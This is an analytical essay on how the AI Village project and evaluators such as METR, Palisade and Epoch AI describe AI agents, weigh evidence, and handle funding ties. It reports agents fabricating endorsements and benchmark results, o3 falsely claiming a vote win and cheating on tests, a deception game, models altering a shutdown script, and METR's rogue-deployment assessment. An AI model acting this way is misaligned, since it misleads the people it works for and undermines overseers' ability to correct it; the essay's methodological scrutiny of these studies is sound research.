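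A short restriction on access delays a model's testing rather than preventing it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, starting with selected organizations and promising wider access within days. Astra seems to have reached the Village by mid-September, because the profile of Muse Spark describes that model adopting a code-checking tool from Astra around then. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the profile, so the order of events may not be exact.

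Wider access didn't give the public everything that OpenAI had tested, because the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. Willison lists Astra's scores as 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test, and 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, the test involved in the Hugging Face attack. An experimenter with ordinary access could run Astra for months without seeing the abilities behind those scores, so even an experiment that includes every model can miss part of what a model can do.

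Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, also with restricted access at first. AI Digest's *Kimi K3* reproduces that agent's memory from November 5, which mentions Argon among the other agents, so Argon had joined them within about five weeks. Google may have opened the model to ordinary customers by then. Sage may instead have had special access, but there is no public evidence of that.

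### Different conditions for different agents

Models in the Village don't necessarily get the same test. DeepSeek-V3.2 needs a script that Sage wrote to handle its email, and it sometimes has to ask another agent for help when a job requires clicking. If it fails to publish a web page that Claude publishes easily, the difference could come from the tools rather than the models.

Gemini agents, by contrast, get help that others don't. Besides the reminder about button coordinates, Sage tells them never to use more than one tool in a single response. Binksmith says these instructions prevent mistakes that Gemini models kept making. The instructions probably make the agents more useful, but they also hide a weakness that buyers might want to know about.

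Room assignments also change the work a model does. Gemini 3.1 Pro began in #best, where it helped raise money for charity and produced videos about how language models work. The same model then moved to #rest, where it had different assignments and worked alongside different agents, and it spent days logging another agent's count of poetic fragments.

From July 6 to November 6, 2026, each agent had its own goal. Claude Fable 5 ran an online store, GPT-5.2 tried to get views on YouTube, and GPT-5.6 Luna tried to build relationships with agents outside the Village. This produced more variety than a shared goal would, but one model's work selling stickers can't be compared directly with another's making videos.

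The second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which uses the Claude Code scaffold, provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The two copies seemed about equally competent, so Binksmith concludes that the Village's scaffold probably doesn't limit models much more than other general-purpose scaffolds do. He expects that models could do much better with a scaffold built for one type of task, as they did when programmers gave them special tools for playing Pokémon.

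The two copies behaved differently in the group. According to AI Digest's profile of Opus 4.5, the copy in the ordinary scaffold sent 6.1 chat messages an hour and the other sent 8.2. The first copy gave other agents 0.3 more instructions an hour than it received, while the second received 0.2 more than it gave. The gap of 2.1 messages an hour between the copies is larger than the spread among Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, whose rates ranged from 1.8 to 3.1. A reader could easily mistake an effect of the scaffold for a personality trait of the model. With only one copy in each scaffold, though, the gap could also come from chance or from the roles the two copies happened to take.

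Four months of observation can rule out a very large difference in competence, but not a moderate one. Even if someone had scored 100 separate tasks for each copy and both had succeeded about half the time, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 14 percentage points. Running Gemini in a scaffold based on Google's tools would be more informative, because Gemini is the family that needed extra instructions.

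Outsiders can check some of this. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* includes about 300 session records from the agents that used the Claude Code scaffold. Sage hasn't published the Village's code, but the dataset comes with a dated list of changes to prompts, tools, memory and the roster. Sage tells researchers to read the list before drawing conclusions about how behavior changed over time.

### A ranking that developers could practice for

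Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, shows how unequal testing can distort results when developers take part. A visitor asks a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site, now run by the company LMArena, turns these votes into scores. Developers care about the scores because a high rank is good advertising.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan, Alex Wang and colleagues found that a few developers could test several versions of a model privately and withdraw the ones they didn't want to publish. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

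Private testing can raise a score even if the model is no better. Every score depends partly on which visitors happen to vote and what they ask. If 27 equally good versions have scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one will be about 20 points above its true level on average, an advantage that a developer testing only one version doesn't get.

Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how often the site showed each developer's models. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the site's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. More data gives a developer more real questions to train on. In one experiment, adding data from the site to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

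LMArena disputed the findings. It said that it published only the score of the version a developer released, that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that the site was not unfair just because one developer chose to submit more models than others. It also said that the simulations were flawed and that the 112 percent gain came from Arena-Hard, a separate automated test, rather than the live ranking. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes in the ranking, though others came from universities.

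The reply is right that the experiment doesn't measure how much anyone gained on the live ranking. Votes cast after a model's release should also reduce the effect of luck. But equal permission to test doesn't give a small laboratory the means to build 27 versions, and a laboratory that chooses its release from a large batch still has an advantage when only that version's score is published.

The Village gives developers no comparable opportunity to practice, because Sage runs released models in public and the Village's goals keep changing. A closer parallel is that models get unequal exposure. AI Digest's agent profiles list 1,841 active hours for GPT-5 and 166 for Grok 4. If each model made one memorable mistake every 50 hours, GPT-5 would have about 37 and Grok 4 would have 3. A writer looking for a funny story would find far more about GPT-5, even though both models made mistakes at the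 same rate.

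## How the models' behavior is described

The Gemini 2.5 Pro agent has sent 43,181 chat messages and taken 358,414 actions on its computer, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. A post about the agent can describe a few dozen of them. Binksmith admits that Sage's staff can show readers only a fraction of what the agents do and miss a lot themselves, so someone has to choose which episodes to describe and how to word them.

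A post can mislead readers through false statements, atypical episodes, or words that imply more than anyone observed. The choice of episodes alone can greatly distort the picture. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's sessions contain something bizarre, and a writer is 20 times as likely to write up a bizarre session as an ordinary one. The ratio of bizarre to ordinary sessions is then 2 to 98 overall but 40 to 98 among those published, so about 29 percent of the published sessions will be bizarre.

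### Error, hallucination or lie

Heifer International turned down the agents' benefits tool twice, in separate emails to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection, but it adopted the phrase. Tens of emails later, it was telling people that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

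That last claim is false. Calling it an error, a hallucination or a lie requires more evidence about how the agent came to make it.

| Word | What it implies | Evidence it needs | The Heifer claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | The claim doesn't match the facts | The agent's email and Heifer's replies | Established |
| Error | The agent went wrong while using the information it had | The agent's prompt at the time, and a plausible route from there to the claim | Plausible for "validated", since Sonnet 4.5 had misled the group |
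| Hallucination | The agent produced a detail with no basis in its information | A search of the whole prompt that finds no source for the detail | Plausible for "deploying globally" |
| Lie | The agent had the truth and stated the opposite in order to mislead | Reasoning that states the plan, or tests in which the claim appears only when it could work | Not established |

Tekofsky found both the rejection and the "social proof" claim in Opus 4.1's memory, which is included in every prompt. This counts against an innocent error, because the agent had the correct information. It doesn't establish a lie either, because Tekofsky found no plan to mislead anyone in the agent's reasoning. She suggests "doublethink", George Orwell's word for holding two contradictory beliefs at once. That term slightly overstates the evidence, since the memory file contains two incompatible notes and the agent may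 have used one and ignored the other.

An experiment could narrow this down by giving fresh copies of Opus 4.1 the same outreach task and the same rejection, but showing only half of them Sonnet 4.5's message. If only the copies that saw the message inflated the claim, the message would be the likely cause. If those copies stopped inflating it once they learned that recipients would check with Heifer, the word "lie" would be easier to defend.

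Tekofsky decided not to call the agents' falsehoods lies because nobody knows what they intended. But in the list of posts on AI Digest's *Village blog*, the subtitle of her post is "Errors, hallucinations, and lies in the AI Village".

### What each pressure predicts

If risk-minded funders influence Sage's posts, the posts should make agents look more dangerous than the transcripts do, whichever company trained them. If Sage depends on a developer, the posts should describe that developer's models more favorably than competitors' models. If Sage wants a larger audience, the posts should include more comedy and drama and leave out competent but dull work.

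These predictions overlap because a story about agents inventing endorsements is both alarming and funny, so it would suit a worried funder and also attract readers. Differences in how Sage describes each developer's models are more informative, because neither pressure gives Sage a reason to favor Claude over GPT.

Sage had an incentive to please its audience. In AI Digest's 2025 appeal, it reported about 15,000 mailing-list subscribers and said its Twitter following had grown from about 800 to 3,800 in two and a half months. It credited most of its recent reach on Twitter to the Village and an explainer about METR's time horizons. Its followers included technical staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

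The writer's own taste could produce the same effects as any of these pressures. Tekofsky wrote eight of the 12 posts on one version of the Village blog, so if most posts are funny, Tekofsky's sense of humor may be one reason. Binksmith wrote two posts, two outside watchers wrote another, and the last, about selling T-shirts, carries the byline of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Besides the post on false claims, Sage describes the agents in four others. Tekofsky counted words in the group chat in *The AI Village in Numbers* and also compared the two charity fundraisers. Kozobarich and Horwitz described two agents in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. In *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, Sage compared its agents with those that attacked Hugging Face.

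| Subject of the post | Authorship | Method and counts | Stated caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word use, September 2025 | Staff | Automated counts of chat from 12 agents over 24 weeks, with 2 to 286 hours for each agent | Uncontrolled; half the models came from OpenAI |
| False claims, November 2025 | Staff | Reading of about 300 attempted emails by four Claude agents, 7 by GPT-5 and 7 by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Intent unknown; the other agents wrote few emails or none |
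| Two Gemini agents, February 2026 | Guests | Many hours of watching, with no systematic count | Not rigorous; the visible reasoning may be another model's summary |
| Second fundraiser, May 2026 | Staff | Money raised, about $2,000 against $510, with sketches of the agents | A field experiment that nobody can repeat exactly |
| Hugging Face comparison, 2026 | Staff | Examples under 14 headings, with no rates | Hindsight; examples chosen because they fit |

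### Seven honest emails

Tekofsky reports that most of the 300 emails contained falsehoods, but that only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses. Without the delivery figure, a reader would think the agents had misled hundreds of charities and journalists.

Tekofsky's comparison between agents is weaker. The four Claude agents attempted about 75 emails each on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only seven. All seven were accurate, and she named it the "Most Honest Village Agent So Far". But seven accurate emails are compatible with a fairly high rate of falsehood. If an agent had a 35 percent chance of putting something false in each email, independently of the others, it would still write seven accurate ones about 5 percent of the time.

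The problem is worse because the emails weren't independent. When the Claude agents promoted their puzzle game, most took five to ten emails to drift away from the facts, and Gemini may have stopped before it reached that point. Tekofsky makes this allowance for GPT-5, whose seven emails included made-up endorsements, saying it might have made wilder claims if it had sent dozens. She had other evidence for Gemini's award, since it seemed to exaggerate its successes less than the Claude agents did, but she also found it wrongly blaming software bugs for its own misclicks.

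She had no emails from OpenAI's o3 but guessed that they wouldn't have been very truthful. The guess is reasonable, because o3 had announced, without checking the result, that it had won a vote on its leadership when 9 of the 13 votes were against it. However, her ranking of honesty in emails therefore includes an agent whose emails she didn't have.

The post's best evidence about o3 came from a small test. Tekofsky suspected that o3 invented placeholder details, such as a username, and later forgot they were fake. She gave the models fresh memories, which removed the effect of old ones, and asked them to do things like set up a Twitter account or a personal website. o3 invented details far more readily than the others did, although she gives no counts. For the website, it made up a person called Alex Doe.

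Tekofsky described o3 less carefully in a caption that mentions "the heavy burden of being a power-seeking AI". She later explained, in *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, that when she says o3 seems manipulative, she means that it comes across that way to an observer, but a reader of the caption would have no way to know this.

### Intent in 109,000 summaries

In the November post, Tekofsky wrote that nobody at Sage had noticed an agent stating a plan to lie and then lying. Sage then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did. Tekofsky reported in AI Digest's February 2026 review of the year that the agents gave fake web addresses or claimed to have done things they had not done.

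The behavior appeared in about one in 1,700 of the 109,000 summaries, or 0.06 percent. Sage corrected an earlier, more reassuring statement, which a group that wanted to protect developers could have let stand. It also reported the total number of summaries, so readers could see how rare the behavior was. A group that only wanted to frighten people could have left that number out.

The rate has two weaknesses. An agent can mislead people without writing down a plan, so 64 is probably too low as a count of deliberate falsehoods. The review also covered summaries instead of the agents' full reasoning, and a summary can contain things the agent never wrote. When the Gemini agents' reasoning took on a breezy new voice, full of phrases like "easy peasy", Kozobarich and Horwitz suspected that a smaller model was rewriting the original. In one case, the visible reasoning called two rival agents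 "smug bastards" while Gemini 2.5 Pro was congratulating them in the chat. An observer can't tell whether the insult reflects concealed resentment or was exaggerated in the summary.

The review also doesn't break down the 64 cases by developer. Comparing those counts with the number of summaries for each model would be one of the simplest ways to check for favoritism.

### What the word counts can support

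For her September 2025 post, Tekofsky analyzed the chat with VADER, which scores text using a list of words people have rated as positive or negative, and the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links words to emotions such as trust and disgust. She found that OpenAI models led on several measures of style. GPT-4o was the most cheerful, o3 had the richest vocabulary and GPT-5 was the most formal. The post's subtitle includes the claim that OpenAI "offers most polite, most cheerful, and most eloquent model".

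Tekofsky warned that OpenAI models might have led on three measures by chance. Six of the 12 models came from OpenAI, so if every model were equally likely to lead on a measure, an OpenAI model would lead on any three given measures 12.5 percent of the time.

That calculation would be right if she had chosen three measures in advance. She looked at about eight, including message length, positive and negative words, vocabulary, sentence length, contractions, emojis and slang. With eight independent measures, the chance that OpenAI would lead on at least three is:

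1 − (1 + 8 + 28) / 256 ≈ 0.86

Three wins are close to what chance would give. The measures aren't independent, since a writer who avoids contractions also tends to write longer sentences, but the pattern is weaker than it looks from the 12.5 percent figure. Some leads also came from very little text. For example, o4-mini used the most slang but had been in the Village for only two hours.

The word counts are more useful for checking the portrayal of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Village's most famous character. Gemini published a plea for help in July 2025, and Sage treated its distress as one of the year's big stories in its posts. But less than 6 percent of any agent's language was negative, and Gemini scored barely higher than o3 and lower than Claude Opus 4.1. Its negative language peaked around July 15, about when it published the plea, but over the whole 24 weeks it wrote mostly neutral text,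 like the other agents. This doesn't prove the portrayal wrong, because a word list can miss a persecution story told in technical language.

### Four descriptions of Gemini

Kozobarich and Horwitz call the Gemini agents the Village's "resident tragedians". Gemini 3 Pro treated its inbox as a war. They describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "Bug Czar" that once led the other agents in a week of documenting 26 bugs and gave its troubles names like "The Seven Layers of Validation Hell". It published 17 Substack posts during the blogging goal, two of them titled "Anatomy of a Cascading Failure".

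The two writers aren't affiliated with Sage and say they are enthusiasts. Their numbers lack context. Two of the 17 posts had the gloomy title, but the essay doesn't describe the other 15.

Sage's staff have described the same agent in medical terms. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (July 2026) attributes the agent's "unique mental health problems" to more than 1,427 hours of running, and describes its "mental state" before the other agents tried to help it. The review of 2025 had suggested that Sage's first attempt to cheer it up might be history's first AI mental health intervention. A guest post on AI Digest later called the agent a case study of "compounding misalignment", meaning a growing departure from what its developer intended.

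The simplest description is that the agent kept misclicking and wrote in its memory that the system was broken. In later sessions, it read the note and expected more bugs. Sage offered this explanation in its review, and noted that it ran only one copy of each model, so it couldn't tell whether a fresh copy would do the same. Describing the behavior as comedy, illness, misalignment or the result of a bad note in a memory file suggests very different fixes for Google, and the published evidence fits the bad note at least as well as the other descriptions.

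Tekofsky's post on the second fundraiser has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its heading calls the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro a "Fully-Fledged Conspiracy Theorist" because the model's memory listed discussion threads to avoid so as to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky kept this heading, although she also tells readers that she checked older versions of the memory and found a sensible origin. Agents had been talking to themselves in circles on a social site, so Gemini 3.1 Pro marked those threads as a waste of time. When it condensed its memory, the practical note became a warning about its sanity.

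The same post calls Kimi K2.6 a "Bandwagon Hero" that picked up nearly every bad habit in the group, but Kimi had joined in the last days of the fundraiser, too late for anyone to learn much about its habits. A claim about Claude Opus is better supported, with figures showing that it had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging site for agents.

Nothing in the fundraiser post makes AI look especially dangerous, though a writer trying to please funders worried about AI could have opened with the agents' growing independence. The post's intended audience explains its jokes much better than a wish to please those funders does.

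### Kinder to Claude?

Sage's summaries often favor Anthropic's agents. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, from September 2025, describes them as earnest workhorses and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as someone who would serve lemon cookies to visitors. According to Sage's review of 2025, the Claude agents "led on nearly every goal", while OpenAI's tended to ignore goals and distract everyone. Two of Sage's donors have held Anthropic shares, so a critic could see these favorable descriptions as evidence of a conflict of interest.

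Some of the praise is based on results. Claude Opus 4 made $126 in profit in the contest to sell merchandise, compared with about $40 for its competitors. It was also the only agent to win a video game in a way that Sage thought showed skill. The contest result is real, but one copy of a model winning one contest is weak evidence about the model in general.

The harshest post about any company's models is also about Claude. Tekofsky titles its section on the 300 emails "Clauding the Truth" and reports that Claude agents made up customer testimonials, usage figures and partnerships, and that Opus 4 claimed success for software that didn't work. According to the 2025 review, Opus 4 also claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them.

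The Hugging Face comparison is much more favorable to the Claude agents. Under the heading of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, Sage writes that it hasn't caught the Claude agents cheating so far. It writes that Gemini agents "casually make up data" and that GPT agents "have blatantly cheated from the start", citing o3 cheating on a personality test and GPT-5.5 cheating at Wordle. Sage also reports that only the Claude agents refused to let Stockfish, a chess program, choose their moves in a tournament.

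This is hard to reconcile with the earlier posts. Claude invented usage figures and benchmark results, which should count against it if making up data counts against Gemini. Tekofsky had given Gemini 2.5 Pro her award for honesty, and Kozobarich and Horwitz wrote that it wasn't known for false reporting. Sage may have been thinking of newer Gemini models. It may also have counted only cheating in games and tests, which would exclude Claude's emails but not its benchmark claims.

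This is the best published example of the bias that dependence on Anthropic, or loyalty to it, would be expected to produce. But it is only a few sentences in one post, and a writer who had spent months watching diligent Claude agents could have written them without thinking about anyone's shares in the company.

Sage uses Claude to describe competing models, which is a less obvious source of bias. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the life story on Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile page, which calls the agent the Village's "most devoted chronicler of its own obstacles". Sage's usual warning about inaccuracies doesn't cover tone. It would be easy to check whether a Gemini or GPT model writes kinder profiles of models in its own family.

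### Seeing Hugging Face in the Village

Sage argued after the Hugging Face attack that observers of the Village could have predicted much of what OpenAI's agents did. The two groups ran under very different conditions. Sage had 27 agents on 27 models, with internet access, a shared chat, safeguards always on and an email address for help. OpenAI had about 1,200 agents on two models, sometimes without safeguards and supposedly without internet access or any way to communicate.

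Sage compares 14 features of the attack with the Village and describes a similar Village episode for most of them. In both places, leaders emerged, and agents divided up the work and accepted bad instructions from one another. Sage reports no real match for three features. It hadn't seen agents turn to desperate strategies because a goal was impossible or pursue secret aims for the good of the group, and it hadn't studied time pressure.

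Some of the other matches are loose. One, under a heading about conflicting goals leading to misalignment, compares agents that broke into another company with an agent that declined to deceive its teammates. The example is a game in which a secret saboteur had to sneak references to eggs into the agents' code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to play the saboteur because it might get caught and lose the chance to work on the game. Kozobarich describes the same game and attributes some agents' reluctance to their helpfulness.

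Sage concedes that hindsight made the matching easier and that it chose episodes to fit. With more than a year of transcripts, it could probably find one example of almost any common behavior. A convincing prediction would need a list written before the attack, including things that then did not happen. METR at least reported how many agents took part, while Sage gives no rate for any of its 14 features.

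The comparison is more alarming than the fundraiser post, as the funder explanation predicts. It also helps Sage look useful, since a project that foresaw a serious incident is easier to fund than one that publishes funny stories.

### The request for less cute stories

In mid-2025, a reader commenting on Kokotajlo's essay complained about the tone. He hoped Sage would choose less "cute" goals and framing, and would report the agents' darker tendencies, such as cheating, without making people find them adorable.

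Binksmith replied that Sage had reported cheating in a race between Wikipedia pages, and that o3 had recently produced some self-serving falsehoods, including a claim that it had won the leadership vote. But he said the agents' general behavior had been "positive, cooperative, clumsy-but-seemingly-well-intentioned", and Sage had reported it that way. He noted that he was anthropomorphizing a bit, and he hoped a wider range of goals would show a wider range of behavior.

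The reader also objected to the goals, because all the agents shared the unusually kind aim of charity. Even an accurate account of such goals can give too favorable a picture of the models. Binksmith's reply also relies on a judgment about typical behavior, but he gave no count to support it.

Later posts became darker. The November post on falsehoods came about five months after the exchange, and in March 2026 Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* described the saboteur game. Only Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 deceived the group, each on its second try. DeepSeek's agent became so suspicious that it mistook GPT-5's untidy indentation for a hidden code, and the group voted GPT-5 out.

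The saboteur game was partly a response to agents' growing ability, since Tekofsky argues that better deception would make them harder to trust. When agents deceive others because the rules require it, they demonstrate skill but reveal little about whether they would do it unasked. Posts about deception were becoming more common partly because Sage had started asking agents to deceive.

### Palisade's experiment and its critics

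Palisade Research avoids some of these problems by running the same test many times. It reported more than 100,000 trials with 13 models for its 2025 experiment, in which some models altered a shutdown script partway through a set of math problems. In some versions of the test, some models interfered in up to 97 percent of trials, even when explicitly told not to.

Palisade could state how often the behavior occurred, which Sage rarely can. The argument was about Palisade's word for the behavior, "resistance". To most people, resisting shutdown suggests that the model wants to keep running.

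Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models were more likely confused about priorities. The models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggested that it put the task first. When the two researchers explicitly told models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 stopped interfering. The researchers had a possible interest in this result, since their employer makes Gemini. Nanda was also a donor to AI Digest, which runs other agent experiments.

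Palisade then varied the wording in its tests. Clearer instructions reduced the interference, but some models still interfered. Models also interfered more often when told they would never run again after being shut down. Palisade took this as a reason not to dismiss self-preservation as an explanation, but acknowledged that it couldn't firmly explain the behavior. A model trained on human stories might respond to such a warning by imitating a character who fears death, which would be worth knowing about but isn't the same as a drive to survive.

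In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made a broader criticism, comparing research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked good controls and saw human qualities in animals they had become fond of. The comparison fits the Village even better than Palisade, because Sage's staff have worked with some of their agents for more than a year and have given them personalities.

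Palisade's trials show that models interfered often under certain conditions, though the word "resistance" suggests a motive that the number of cases can't establish. Tekofsky was more cautious about motive and declined to say that the Claude agents lied, but she had much weaker evidence about how often each model would behave as those agents did.

### How to test the posts against the transcripts

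Sage has released the material for a better test. It updates the data about weekly and gives access on request. It removes some details, including its server addresses, and leaves the rest unaltered. AI Digest's *Request access to the AI Village dataset* tells researchers to treat an agent's account of its own work as a claim and check it against the screenshots. Each record has a timestamp that matches the public replay on the Village website, so researchers can also compare the data with what viewers saw.

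A test of the posts could work like this:

1. Draw sessions at random from the transcripts, with equal numbers from each developer. Add every session that Sage described in a post, without the post's wording.
2. Replace the agents' names throughout and blur them in screenshots.
3. Give each session to at least two people, known as coders, who don't know which sessions Sage published. Between them, the coders should hold different views about AI risk, and none should work for a developer.
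4. Ask what happened, whether any statement was false, how serious it was and how memorable the session was. Only then ask whether words like "lie" or "power-seeking" fit.
5. Compare the published sessions with the random ones, first overall and then for each developer.

Each pressure would produce a different pattern in the published sessions. If worry about AI shaped the choice of episodes, published sessions would be more serious than random ones for every developer's models. If Sage wanted an audience, they would be more memorable, whether sinister or sweet. Suppose that 10 percent of random sessions were troubling for each of Claude and GPT, but that 30 percent of Sage's published Claude sessions and 50 percent of its published GPT sessions were troubling. The posts would exaggerate trouble by 20 percentage points for Claude and 40 for GPT, and the 20-point difference would suggest that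 Sage treated Claude more kindly.

Hiding the models' names from coders would be difficult because the agents had recognizable habits. GPT-5 never used contractions in the chat, o3 favored spreadsheets, and one agent gave a bug the distinctive name "The Schrodinger's Repository". Coders should therefore guess the developer at the end of each session. If the apparent favoritism appears only in sessions where they guessed correctly, their opinions of the companies might explain it.

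Simple agreement between coders can also mislead. Suppose two coders each call 10 percent of sessions deceptive, and they agree on 90 percent of sessions. Two people who applied the label at random at that rate would agree on 82 percent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that allows for this, compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

That is only moderate agreement. If the coders agreed on what an agent did but repeatedly disagreed about whether it was deceptive, that would show that their dispute was about the meaning of "deceptive".

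If two coders each spent 20 minutes on every session, a study of 300 random sessions and 150 published ones would take 300 hours. The largest of AI Digest's grants for analyzing the data, at $6,000, would pay them $20 an hour and leave nothing for anyone else. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, could supply some of the labor because it has a group working on the Village's data, including signs of deception.

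Such a study could detect only a large difference between developers. With 100 random sessions from each of three developers and a true rate of 10 percent, the margin of error on the difference between two developers would be about 8 points. Because the agents share a chat room, sessions from the same week resemble one another. If the study took five sessions from each week and they were modestly correlated, 100 sessions could provide only as much information as about 56 independent ones, which would raise the margin to 11 points.

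Binksmith suggests several questions to researchers, including which agents exaggerate their success the most. He has also offered to republish good analysis that suits Sage's readers. Sage would then be paying for a check on its own posts, controlling access to the data and choosing which results to promote. A researcher could reduce the risk of bias by publishing the coding questions and the method of choosing sessions before asking for the data, and by promising to publish the results whatever they were.

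## What makes an experimenter independent

A researcher who promises in advance to publish whatever the Village transcripts show becomes more independent of Sage, even if Sage is paying and the researcher has strong opinions about AI. People often confuse independence with neutrality (having no view on the question) and with disclosure (telling readers about one's ties).

### Views, vetoes and confessions

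Experimenters can be independent without being neutral. Suppose a group of researchers expects AI to end in disaster, and a donor funds them for five years with no conditions. If their agents turn out to be honest and harmless, they can publish that without asking anyone. They may be slow to believe it, so readers should check how they chose their examples. The grant protects their independence only until they need another one, so by the fourth year they may be wondering what the donor would like to read.

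Suppose researchers with no opinion about AI write ten reports for a developer that must approve each one before publication. Five are favorable and five are not. If the developer blocks two of the unfavorable ones, five of the eight published reports are favorable, or 63 percent instead of 50. The researchers' neutrality can't prevent this because they don't control which reports are published.

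A group that discloses a tie but can't act against it is harder to judge. METR comes close to this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR wanted to know whether agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to shut down.

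The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could redact information about itself or leave the exercise without METR announcing it. METR writes that it offered the option to leave unannounced, and was more willing to accept redactions, partly because it needs good relations with companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

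Readers are better off knowing this, but they still can't tell how much to discount the report, because a careful editor might have cut the same claims anyway. The admission also doesn't make METR more independent. One reader commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

Personal ties raise the same problem, and METR can't easily end them. It has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for financial auditors, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

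Under a test in METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applies this test to the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation groups. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel about this pattern if the companies were BP and Shell.

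Bak-Coleman is right that putting a charity between a shareholder and an evaluator doesn't remove the shareholder's interest. However, on a map of such ties, one line could stand for someone's former job and another for a donor that pays nine-tenths of the bills. The test of independence also depends on what outsiders know, because they can trust a group too much if nobody has told them who funds it.

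### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Under its contract, Epoch could not reveal this until around December 20, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2 percent.

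Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and the late disclosure caused an outcry in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see.

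Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken this agreement or that Epoch had changed a problem to suit it. But Epoch had signed away the right to decide when to disclose the tie, so it couldn't tell readers when they most needed to know.

Epoch AI now publishes much more about its funders. *Funders* lists three projects for OpenAI, which were developing FrontierMath, auditing its data, and building a verifier for a related set of unsolved problems. It also lists work for Google DeepMind and xAI and a small pilot for Anthropic. Epoch promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access agreements, and it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it takes on a partner. However, it gives no amounts for this work, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from these developers, and it may leave out projects worth less than $30,000.

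Coefficient Giving supplied $47.8 million, or about 96 percent, of the $50.1 million in donations since June 2022 for which Epoch lists amounts. Its share of all donations is a little lower because Epoch leaves out smaller gifts and gives no figure for one grant from Schmidt Sciences. Even so, Epoch seems to rely on Coefficient Giving at least as heavily as Sage did in 2024.

Epoch describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, and it doesn't lobby. Its list of funders is open, but one donor is dominant. Epoch also has a financial interest in the industry it studies. It invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio, because the gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most.

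### How METR came to refuse employees' money

METR once accepted donations from people who worked at AI companies. In *FYI*, a METR fundraising post, its founder Elizabeth Barnes wrote that METR was open to such gifts as long as they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She gave this and METR's free use of models as examples of its conflicting incentives. The post probably dates from 2025, because a commenter wrote that a grant METR announced in October 2024 had come "last year".

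METR has since changed its policy, and its *Why donate?* says that it can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The change had happened by mid-September 2026, when Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported that METR took no money from lab employees.

METR doesn't explain the change on its donation page, but by then it could afford to be stricter and lose a few donors. Barnes had written in the earlier post that fundraising limited METR's hiring to some degree, because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. In an August 2026 entry in its *Updates*, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, more than 140 times the $492,000 in Sage's known 2025 funding from everyone except Open Philanthropy. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Barnes says METR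 now struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised.

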